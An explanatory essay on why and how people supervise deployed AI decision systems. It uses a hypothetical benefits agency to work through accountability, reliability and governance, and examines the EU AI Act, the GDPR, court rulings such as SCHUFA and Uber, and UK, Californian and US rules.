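# Accountability, reliability and governance as reasons for human supervision of deployed AI

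## What it means to supervise an AI system, and three reasons for requiring it

Human supervision of AI means assigning people to limit, watch, review or correct an AI system that an organisation has put to use. Laws, technical standards and company policies often require it, especially where someone could lose money, health or liberty because of the system's output. They typically call for a person who must approve that output, or who can at least stop it, but they are often vague about what that person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how American and European law treats such people, that policymakers rarely say what role they want the person to play.

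A hypothetical but realistic public agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a week. An AI system reads each claim with its supporting documents and proposes whether to pay it, pay less, or refuse it. The proposal appears on a caseworker's screen, and nothing takes effect until the caseworker approves it or overrides it, which means replacing or blocking the system's output.

Three people might each insist on keeping the caseworker for a different reason. A claimant whose rent depends on the outcome wants someone who has to answer for it. An engineer who helped build the system knows it makes mistakes, for example when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, and wants someone to catch them. The agency's director has to show auditors that the agency manages the system it runs. The EDPS (2026), which enforces data protection law on the EU's own institutions, gives directors a reason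 to care about this. Its checklist on automated decisions calls for oversight that is clearly defined, properly documented and backed by training and organisational practice.

These three could agree on the caseworker and later find that they wanted one for different reasons. The engineer would replace the caseworker with a checking program if it caught more mistakes. The claimant would not, because nobody can call a program to a hearing. The director would accept either, as long as someone was assigned to run the check and keep a record of it.

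### In, on and after the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the caseworker's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces a decision and acts on it. A *human in the loop* must act, usually by approving the output, before it takes effect. The agency's caseworkers are in the loop because no claim can proceed until one of them acts.

With a *human on the loop*, the system would instead issue decisions by itself while a caseworker watched and could step in. If the caseworkers went home, decisions would keep going out. A *human after the loop* reviews decisions that have already taken effect, perhaps by rereading a sample of last month's refusals or hearing appeals.

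All three labels are about timing. Nobody can tell from them whether the person has the hours, the knowledge or the authority to make a difference. Crootof and colleagues leave this open on purpose. They define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, with no condition that the involvement be effective, because the law so often puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. (Their definition is also broad enough to take in some people whom others would place on the loop.)

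### Control and oversight

A second distinction concerns what the supervisor does. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize regulators and standards bodies for using "oversight" and "control" loosely, often as synonyms. They separate the two and use *supervision* to cover both.

The distinction between control and oversight comes partly from research on company boards, where control means "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. Manheim and Homewood then borrow a grid that other researchers drew up for autonomous weapons. It classifies what people do by time (before, during or after operation) and by level (the technical system, the people working with it, or governance, meaning policy and management). Control covers the first two levels before and during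 operation, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight covers anything done after operation or at the level of governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones.

In the benefits agency, a fixed rule that blocks any refusal when documents are missing is control, and so is the caseworker's required approval. A monthly review of refusals is oversight. The director's decision about which kinds of claim the system may handle is also oversight, even though it is made before any claims arrive.

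Manheim and Homewood also divide oversight into active and passive forms. In *active oversight*, a person monitors the system as it runs and either intervenes or fixes the failures that turn up. In *passive oversight*, no one watches continuously. Some passive oversight is remedial, as when a claimant appeals to a human reviewer or staff correct a batch of wrong decisions. Some only helps prevent future failures, as when accident reports help an organisation avoid a repeat or the prospect of liability makes managers more careful.

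Oversight can also be preventive, but only if detection is connected to something that can stop or change the outcome. Suppose that monitoring software detects that refusals in one district have tripled overnight and alerts a caseworker. The alert may save several hundred people from a wrong letter if the caseworker can hold the batch, but not if the letters go out at noon regardless. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail before its launch, likewise uncovers flaws that remain until someone restricts or repairs the system. Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight ultimately requires control.

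Control does not always require a person to watch the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a fuel injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but which engineers can make safe by specifying its limits beforehand. When nobody can specify all the limits in advance, some continuing human judgement is necessary. This is surely true of benefit claims, which can involve unusual household arrangements and missing payslips.

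Some definitions of oversight, unlike Manheim and Homewood's, include intervention. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes intervention in its definition. Under these definitions, a caseworker who can see everything a system does but can't stop any of it is not performing oversight. Under Manheim and Homewood's, the caseworker is performing oversight without control, a description that has the advantage of naming what is missing.

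Their distinction between oversight and control is not perfectly clean, though. Active oversight includes intervening in a running system, which looks much like control, and they concede that some arrangements blur the two. It seems best to apply the words to activities rather than job titles. The same caseworker, for example, exercises oversight by reading a proposed refusal and control by blocking it.

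### Where the system ends

Whether a person counts as part of a system or as a check on it depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where an automated line makes products and a quality inspector rejects the bad ones. Without any change in the work, the inspector can be described either as someone outside the production line who provides active oversight and corrects failures, or as the human in the loop of a single system of machines and people.

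Manheim and Homewood call this choice a management decision, with consequences for how the organisation runs the system. At the benefits agency, for example, if the caseworkers are part of the system, then a wrong refusal they miss is the system's failure, and the agency needs somebody else to check the combined result. If the caseworkers are outside the system, the agency needs to know how often the AI is wrong without them, because those are the errors they face. An easy mistake is to credit the caseworkers for the system's accuracy and then also present them as the independent check on it.

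Crootof and colleagues make a similar point using lifts. If the task is only moving the car up and down, lifts have had no human in the loop since the operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

### The three requirements

Manheim and Homewood open by noting that people discuss oversight and control as ways to make AI systems accountable, reliable, and able to meet governance and management requirements. The claimant wants the first, the engineer the second, and the director the third. Each of these goals needs a more precise definition.

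- The *accountability requirement* is that an identifiable person or body can be made to explain a decision and bear consequences for it.
- The *reliability requirement* is that the system and its supervisors together make few errors, and few serious ones.
- The *governance requirement* is that the organisation can direct, record, check and correct its use of AI through assigned roles.

An arrangement can meet any one of these and fail the other two. Suppose the agency prints a caseworker's name on every decision letter. The caseworker is accountable, because they must explain the decision to any claimant who asks and face discipline if it was wrong. But if the caseworker approves nearly everything on the screen, the system's errors still reach claimants, and if nobody records how often caseworkers disagree with the system, the director has no way to notice.

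Suppose instead that the system and its reviewers are so good that hardly any claimant receives a wrong decision. The letters come from "the department", no official will discuss them, and only two engineers, who keep no records, know how the whole arrangement works. The decisions are highly reliable, but the few people whom the agency wrongly refuses have nobody to hold responsible, and the director could not say next year whether the system still works.

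Good governance also does not guarantee reliability or accountability. The agency might have a policy, a named owner for each task, complete logs and a quarterly committee, yet the committee might read an accurate report of a high error rate, decide that lowering it costs too much, and let the errors continue. If responsibility for each refusal is also spread among the committee's members, no claimant can get any of them to answer for it. Manheim and Homewood similarly note that meeting their conditions for meaningful oversight does not by itself assure accountability.

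### Other reasons to want a person there

People also want human supervision for reasons beyond these three requirements. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to fill, and they call the list illustrative. The table shows which requirement, if any, each role serves.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Requirement served |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for individual circumstances, counter bias | Reliability |
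| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it breaks | Reliability |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision acceptable | Accountability, in part |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | None |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Accountability |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None |
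| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | None |

The corrective role is the most familiar. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system that charged people with fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. Correction also covers more than mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a medical system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for this.

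Each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the system reached them but doesn't need to be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues remark that if an organisation only wants a person to absorb the blame, it may be enough for that person to be present without any power.

None of the roles in the table is a governance role, because their definition covers only what a person does within a single decision, and nobody can manage a whole system from there. The stand-in role comes closest, but it only makes the system look managed. They discuss governance later, when they advise lawmakers to regulate the combined human and machine system.

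Dignity is the most important of the roles outside the three requirements. The strong version of the argument holds that a machine's decision on a serious matter reduces a person to a set of data, and that a human decision-maker shows a respect no machine can. A weaker version holds that the human does something useful, such as listening to the claimant's circumstances or allowing a challenge. Correction, justification and accountability already cover the weaker version, but not the strong one. A claimant who holds the strong view would object even to a system that was accurate, answerable and well run, so measuring error rates could not settle the disagreement. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". The argument's force also depends on the setting. Crootof and colleagues point out that concern for dignity applies to a defendant awaiting sentence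 but not to an incoming missile.

*Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, asks whether it matters that a human merely *appears* to be involved, setting aside both accuracy and values such as legitimacy and dignity. For example, a claimant who receives a signed letter may well assume that the person who signed it made a decision.

### Separate origins

The reasons are hard to separate partly because the idea of keeping a person in the loop developed in several fields with different concerns. In aviation, the concern was performance. Crootof and colleagues trace research on dividing tasks between people and machines to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Fitts expected people to have "intensive duties" in this work for many years and wanted sound decisions about what those duties should be. Systems engineers later treated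 people and automation as interdependent, and some three decades after them, Meg Leta Jones urged policymakers to do the same.

Weapons policy supplied much of the vocabulary for human supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that a human operator can override (on the loop) and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It quoted the US Air Force's expectation that people would increasingly move from in the loop to on the loop. A central fear was that no one could be held accountable if a robot chose its own target and killed unlawfully. Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found none of them a satisfactory candidate for blame.

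Two days after that report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a directive, which Human Rights Watch (2013) read as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force. The argument continues, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report on a provision in the annual US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

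European data protection law began with a concern for dignity. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who found that the EU's early limits on automated decisions reflected a fear that a person's "data shadow" would displace the person. The successor law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions "based solely" on automated processing. This gives organisations a reason to add a human to the process, so regulators have reason to ask whether that person's involvement is genuine. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the European position that an organisation cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement.

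These arguments now appear together in the same statutes. Crootof and colleagues read Article 14 of the draft EU AI Act, the human oversight provision, as mixing corrective and dignitary aims within a framework designed for product safety.

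## What laws require of the human supervisor

If the benefits agency were in the EU, two laws would affect its caseworkers differently. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires people to oversee a system like the agency's because the system is risky, and the system stays in the risky class however many people check it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the special rules on automated decisions do not apply when a person is genuinely involved in the decision. The agency would therefore have to prove under the AI Act that its caseworkers have the means to step in, and under the GDPR that they actually took part in deciding.

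### The AI Act: supervisors who can step in

The Act's supervision duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as medical devices, others because their use appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. An organisation might hope that adding a human reviewer would get it off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this reading. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), which quotes them, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". (The Act does exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but the exemption depends on what the system does rather than on who approves its output.)

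Under Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Neighbouring articles already require the provider to address poor data, inaccuracy and weak security, and the supervisor deals with the risks that remain.

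This aim reflects the engineer's reason for keeping the caseworker, which is reliability. It does not include having someone to answer for the outcome. The term "fundamental rights" does cover more than errors, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity and the right to an effective remedy. That leaves room for the dignitary aim that Crootof and colleagues found in the draft. But the operative parts of the article are mostly about catching and stopping failures.

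Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
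- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article covers more than its title suggests, because it includes both what Manheim and Homewood call oversight (monitoring and interpreting) and what they call control (overriding and stopping). All five abilities serve reliability. The power to override also matters for accountability, because it is hard to hold caseworkers responsible for a refusal they could not have changed.

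The list in Article 14 covers what supervisors must be *able* to do. If a caseworker has the training, information and controls to reverse a wrong refusal but never does, the provider may still have met all of the article's requirements. The duty on automation bias is weaker still because it concerns only awareness, and a person can be aware of a bias without resisting it.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

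The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has to plan the supervision before any sale. Article 14(3) allows two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a rule that blocks any refusal when documents are missing. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. For example, the provider of the agency's system might specify that a second caseworker, whom the agency would have to supply, should read every refusal that would leave a household with no income.

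Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". People need these to catch errors, so the requirement serves reliability, but assigning someone is also governance. Deployers sometimes assign someone without meeting the other conditions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, observes that teams asked about Article 26(2) tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who has the job, but not whether that person understands the system or would get into trouble for overriding it.

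Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. This is sensible, as a hospital and a benefits office work differently, but it means the benefits office decides how many caseworkers to employ and how long each can spend on a claim.

Most of the deployer's other duties have more to do with managing the system than with reviewing its individual outputs.

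| What the agency would have to do | Requirement served |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Reliability |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and regulator if it appears to present a risk | Reliability and governance |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Governance |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Governance |
| Use only a system that appears in the EU's register (public bodies) | Governance |
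| Tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them | Accountability, in part |

Telling claimants about the system is only a start on accountability, because it gives them nobody to question. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further by letting people affected by certain high-risk decisions obtain from the deployer a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require the individual supervisor to give this explanation.

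### Two people for a biometric match

The strictest rule on supervisors concerns remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a camera feed with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule gives these people control over whether the deployer can act, and its purpose is reliability.

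The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of "at least two" reviewers, and the article sets no numerical limit on their mistakes. The requirement that they confirm a match "separately" matters at least as much, because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed it may add very little.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26(10) partly makes up for this when police run biometric searches on recorded material to find a particular suspect or convicted person. Police need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. The first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked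 to the offence is exempt. Police also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. Having to justify a search to an outside authority serves accountability, but it does not replace a second person's check of the match, because a judge who authorises the search may never look at the match it produces.

### What is in force

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as the agency's, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply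 the rules.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone. It did change several things around them.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the new dates, the high-risk duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the benefits agency could run an unchanged system without an Article 14 supervisor until then, while a private lender has no such deadline. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, later copies of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same, so a lender could apparently buy one in 2029 and still have none of these duties.

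The Commission may limit how Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products, but only where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

The Omnibus also softened the general duty on organisations to ensure that people who operate AI systems have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations now have to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires competence and training for those who oversee high-risk systems, so the agency could relax general AI training for its press office but not for its caseworkers.

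### The draft standard on human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 are short, and lawmakers expected technical standards to supply much of the detail. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Public authorities must then prove that the product doesn't meet them. A provider can ignore the standard, but would have to prove compliance another way.

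The standard on human oversight has narrowed during drafting. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI regulator, referred to a draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, when Serbia's standards institute listed it in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft had become prEN 18229-3 and covered only transparency and human oversight. The version in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026, covers only human oversight. The German comment period closed on 7 October.

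The remaining steps could go fairly quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible for the draft, decided that AI Act standards could skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. The Commission must then review the finished standard before the Official Journal can cite it. A related standard on quality management has already been through these steps. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

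The draft's contents list, which DIN makes public, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review puts a person after the loop, and the other two put a person on it. The only heading on preventing outputs from taking effect before someone has reviewed them is for biometric identification, but the clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs would also be relevant to the agency's caseworkers.

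Several headings cover problems that Article 14 does not mention: how quickly a supervisor must react, overload, and cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, not just awareness of it. If the final text keeps that clause and makes it demanding, it could make one of the Act's weakest duties relatively concrete.

The draft may help deployers less than it helps providers. According to the scope statement in its British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An agency that wants to know how many caseworkers to assign will probably have to wait for the Commission's guidelines, which the Omnibus requires to cover both Article 14 and Article 26.

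### The GDPR: a right of the person affected

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it already governs decisions that the AI Act's supervision duties will not cover for another year or more. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a refusal of benefits, that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

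The three exceptions are a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, a law that authorises it, and the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 14 requires the provider to make provision for a human supervisor while the system is running, whether or not anyone complains. Under Article 22(3), a person affected by a decision can ask for a human to intervene afterwards, and can take the organisation to court if it refuses. This right mainly serves accountability. It will also correct some errors, but only for people who notice that something is wrong and have the energy to object.

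Article 22 gives the right to human intervention only to people who have received a *solely* automated decision, so it does not apply if a caseworker took part. If courts accept a two-second glance as human involvement, a claimant whose refusal a caseworker approved that way could be worse off than one whose refusal was openly automated. National law may still allow an ordinary appeal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may take fully automated decisions. The bill, which is separate from the Omnibus on AI, would keep the right to human intervention.

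### How courts test whether the human mattered

European data protection authorities set out the usual test for human review in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have since had to decide what evidence satisfies this test.

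The leading EU case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to meet their payment obligations. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

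In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which would not know how the agency had produced it.

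Under the ruling, the decision that mattered came before any bank employee would have looked at the file, so the Court did not need to ask whether one had. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA's practice was not automatically unlawful, since German law might authorise it. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the relevant German provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice told it to check.

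The benefits agency might reply that SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas its system and caseworkers belong to the same organization. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a similar situation two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The public employment service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they would get. The service argued that its counsellors made the final decision. A lower court had accepted this, but the Supreme Administrative Court, relying on SCHUFA, held that the counsellors' formal authority to make the final decision did not settle the matter. It sent the case back for findings on how far the program's result would determine what counsellors did.

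The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the reviewers' role more directly in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers demanded an explanation under the GDPR. Uber replied that these were not automated decisions, because a specialist team investigated the signals and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. The district court had believed Uber in 2021.

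The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. The court treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain how it had reached them. When Uber failed to comply fully, the district court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties.

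In a parallel case against Ola, a rival company, the same court found that fraud probability scores and earnings profiles were used in automated decisions about drivers, and ordered Ola to disclose how they worked. Neither company succeeded in withholding the logic of its systems as a trade secret.

The two Uber judgments differ mostly in what the courts accepted as proof. The district court accepted a description of a procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that people had carried it out with some understanding. An organisation whose only evidence is a flowchart is therefore at risk. The appeal judgment also suggests that having two reviewers, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, does not by itself make a review genuine.

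The SCHUFA ruling depended on how closely outcomes followed the score, while the Amsterdam rulings depended on what the company could prove about the reviewers and their work. Either kind of evidence can mislead. Reviewers may agree with a system nearly all the time because it is nearly always right, and a well-trained reviewer with full authority may still approve everything without proper scrutiny. A court that had both kinds would be much better able to recognise nominal review, which exists on paper but has no realistic chance of changing the outcome.

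A later ruling strengthened the right to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. This provides accountability whether or not the original decision had a supervisor.

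### The United Kingdom, California and the US government

The UK started from the same Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count.

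The UK now generally permits solely automated decisions that do not rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. British law therefore relies less on human involvement before a decision and more on human intervention afterwards. That may be a fair trade-off for the claimant, but it gives less protection to people who never appeal.

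California's privacy regulator has written a more exact test for human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, final since September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt only if a human knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, a business that uses the technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans must notify people, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the business lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

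California's rules come closer than the other texts here to describing what a reviewer must do. A person who has the authority and training but never analyses the output does not count as a reviewer. The rules do not cover public bodies, so they would not apply to a Californian benefits office.

A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 (M-25-21) sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. As in the EU's draft guidelines, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

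These practices address all three requirements, which is unusual. Testing before use, operator training and human oversight with a fail-safe support reliability. Impact assessments, continuing monitoring and a record of waivers support governance. Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, provide accountability. But the memorandum is an executive-branch instruction to agencies, so a later administration can replace it, and it gives claimants no right to sue.

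### No minimum for errors caught

None of these laws and rules sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload, or a rate of disagreement low enough to trigger an investigation. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure describes the system alone, and there is no equivalent for the system and its reviewers together.

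Lawmakers had some reason not to set a minimum share of errors that human supervisors must catch. Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act ties oversight to each system's risks, autonomy and context, and a minimum that suits benefit claims could be too strict or too lax for other uses. The share is also hard to measure, because an agency would have to know about the errors its caseworkers missed.

The drawback is that very different arrangements can look the same to an inspector. If the agency had 20 caseworkers, each working 37.5 hours a week, they could spend four and a half minutes on each of its 10,000 weekly claims, while 100 caseworkers could spend more than 22. Both groups could have the same certificates, override button and written authority to use it. A regulator might argue that four and a half minutes is not the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires, but would have no figure to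 cite.

The European draft standard is the most likely place for a minimum detection rate to appear. It has clauses on overload, on testing for automation bias and on limits to the risk that remains when a provider leaves a measure to the deployer. However, no heading in its contents list refers to such a rate, and a clause that requires a test may not set a pass mark.

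## What accountability demands: a person who can answer for the decision

Most of the AI Act's supervision duties concern catching errors, and they don't specify what it would take for a caseworker to answer for a refusal. A definition from public administration helps. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable enough, and complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

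Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, court, parliament, audit office or journalist.

It is easy to forget the forum, but a caseworker whom nobody is in a position to question is not accountable.

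### A refused claim, step by step

Suppose that a claimant sends in a payslip that covers two months. The agency's system reads it as one month's pay, doubles the claimant's income and proposes a refusal, which a caseworker approves. The claimant appeals to a tribunal. Bovens describes three stages of giving an account, which here would go roughly as follows:

1. The agency informs the tribunal about its conduct. It sets out what it decided, on what evidence and under which rule, and tries to justify the result.
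2. The tribunal questions the agency. It might ask whether anyone opened the payslip, and why the caseworker accepted an income twice as high as the one on the claim form.
3. The tribunal passes judgement. If it finds the refusal wrong, it can order the agency to pay.

Some practices resemble accountability but lack one of these stages. Publishing a full technical description of the system would be transparency, which Bovens considers necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the agency publishes. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the system would be participation, which happens before the agency has any conduct to explain.

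An ombudsman who can investigate but not punish counts as a forum. Bovens writes of "consequences" instead of "sanctions" partly to include ombudsmen, who often secure redress without formal powers and whose findings a parliament can press on a minister. The consequences need not follow in every case, but their possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

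In the tribunal, though, the actor is the agency. The caseworker might never hear about the appeal. One refusal can involve several pairs of actor and forum:

| Forum | Who answers | What the forum might ask | What might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | The agency | Was this refusal correct? | The tribunal reverses it |
| Manager | The caseworker | Did you read the payslip? | Retraining or discipline |
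| Audit office | The director | Why did nobody notice that the system misreads payslips? | A critical report |
| Parliament | The minister | Why did the agency buy this system? | Pressure to resign |

The claimant can start an appeal but is not the forum in any of these relationships, and may never learn whether a manager spoke to the caseworker. A claimant who wants someone to answer for the refusal may be satisfied if the agency loses at the tribunal. If the claimant wants to hear from whoever made the decision, a person must have made it.

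### Answering, blame and liability

Answering for a decision is different from being to blame for it. If the claimant's employer had sent the agency false pay records, the caseworker could explain the refusal in full, and the tribunal could reverse it without faulting the caseworker's work. Someone can also be to blame without having to answer for a decision. A caseworker who approves a batch of refusals without reading them deserves blame even if nobody ever asks the caseworker to explain them.

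Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is also distinct from accountability. The agency might owe the claimant three months' arrears even if nobody was at fault. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) distinguishes the two by whom they affect. Accountability makes a person's future depend on what they decide now. Liability gives the organisation a reason to prevent and repair harm, and it influences an AI system only through how the organisation chooses to deploy it.

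### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI undermines responsibility is about blame and liability. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), pointed out that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, and argued that machines which learn make this unfair. With a premise about the machine itself that most readers would grant, the argument goes like this:

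1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict how it will behave, even in principle.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Therefore, when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom anyone can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias thought that society could either give up such machines, which was unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

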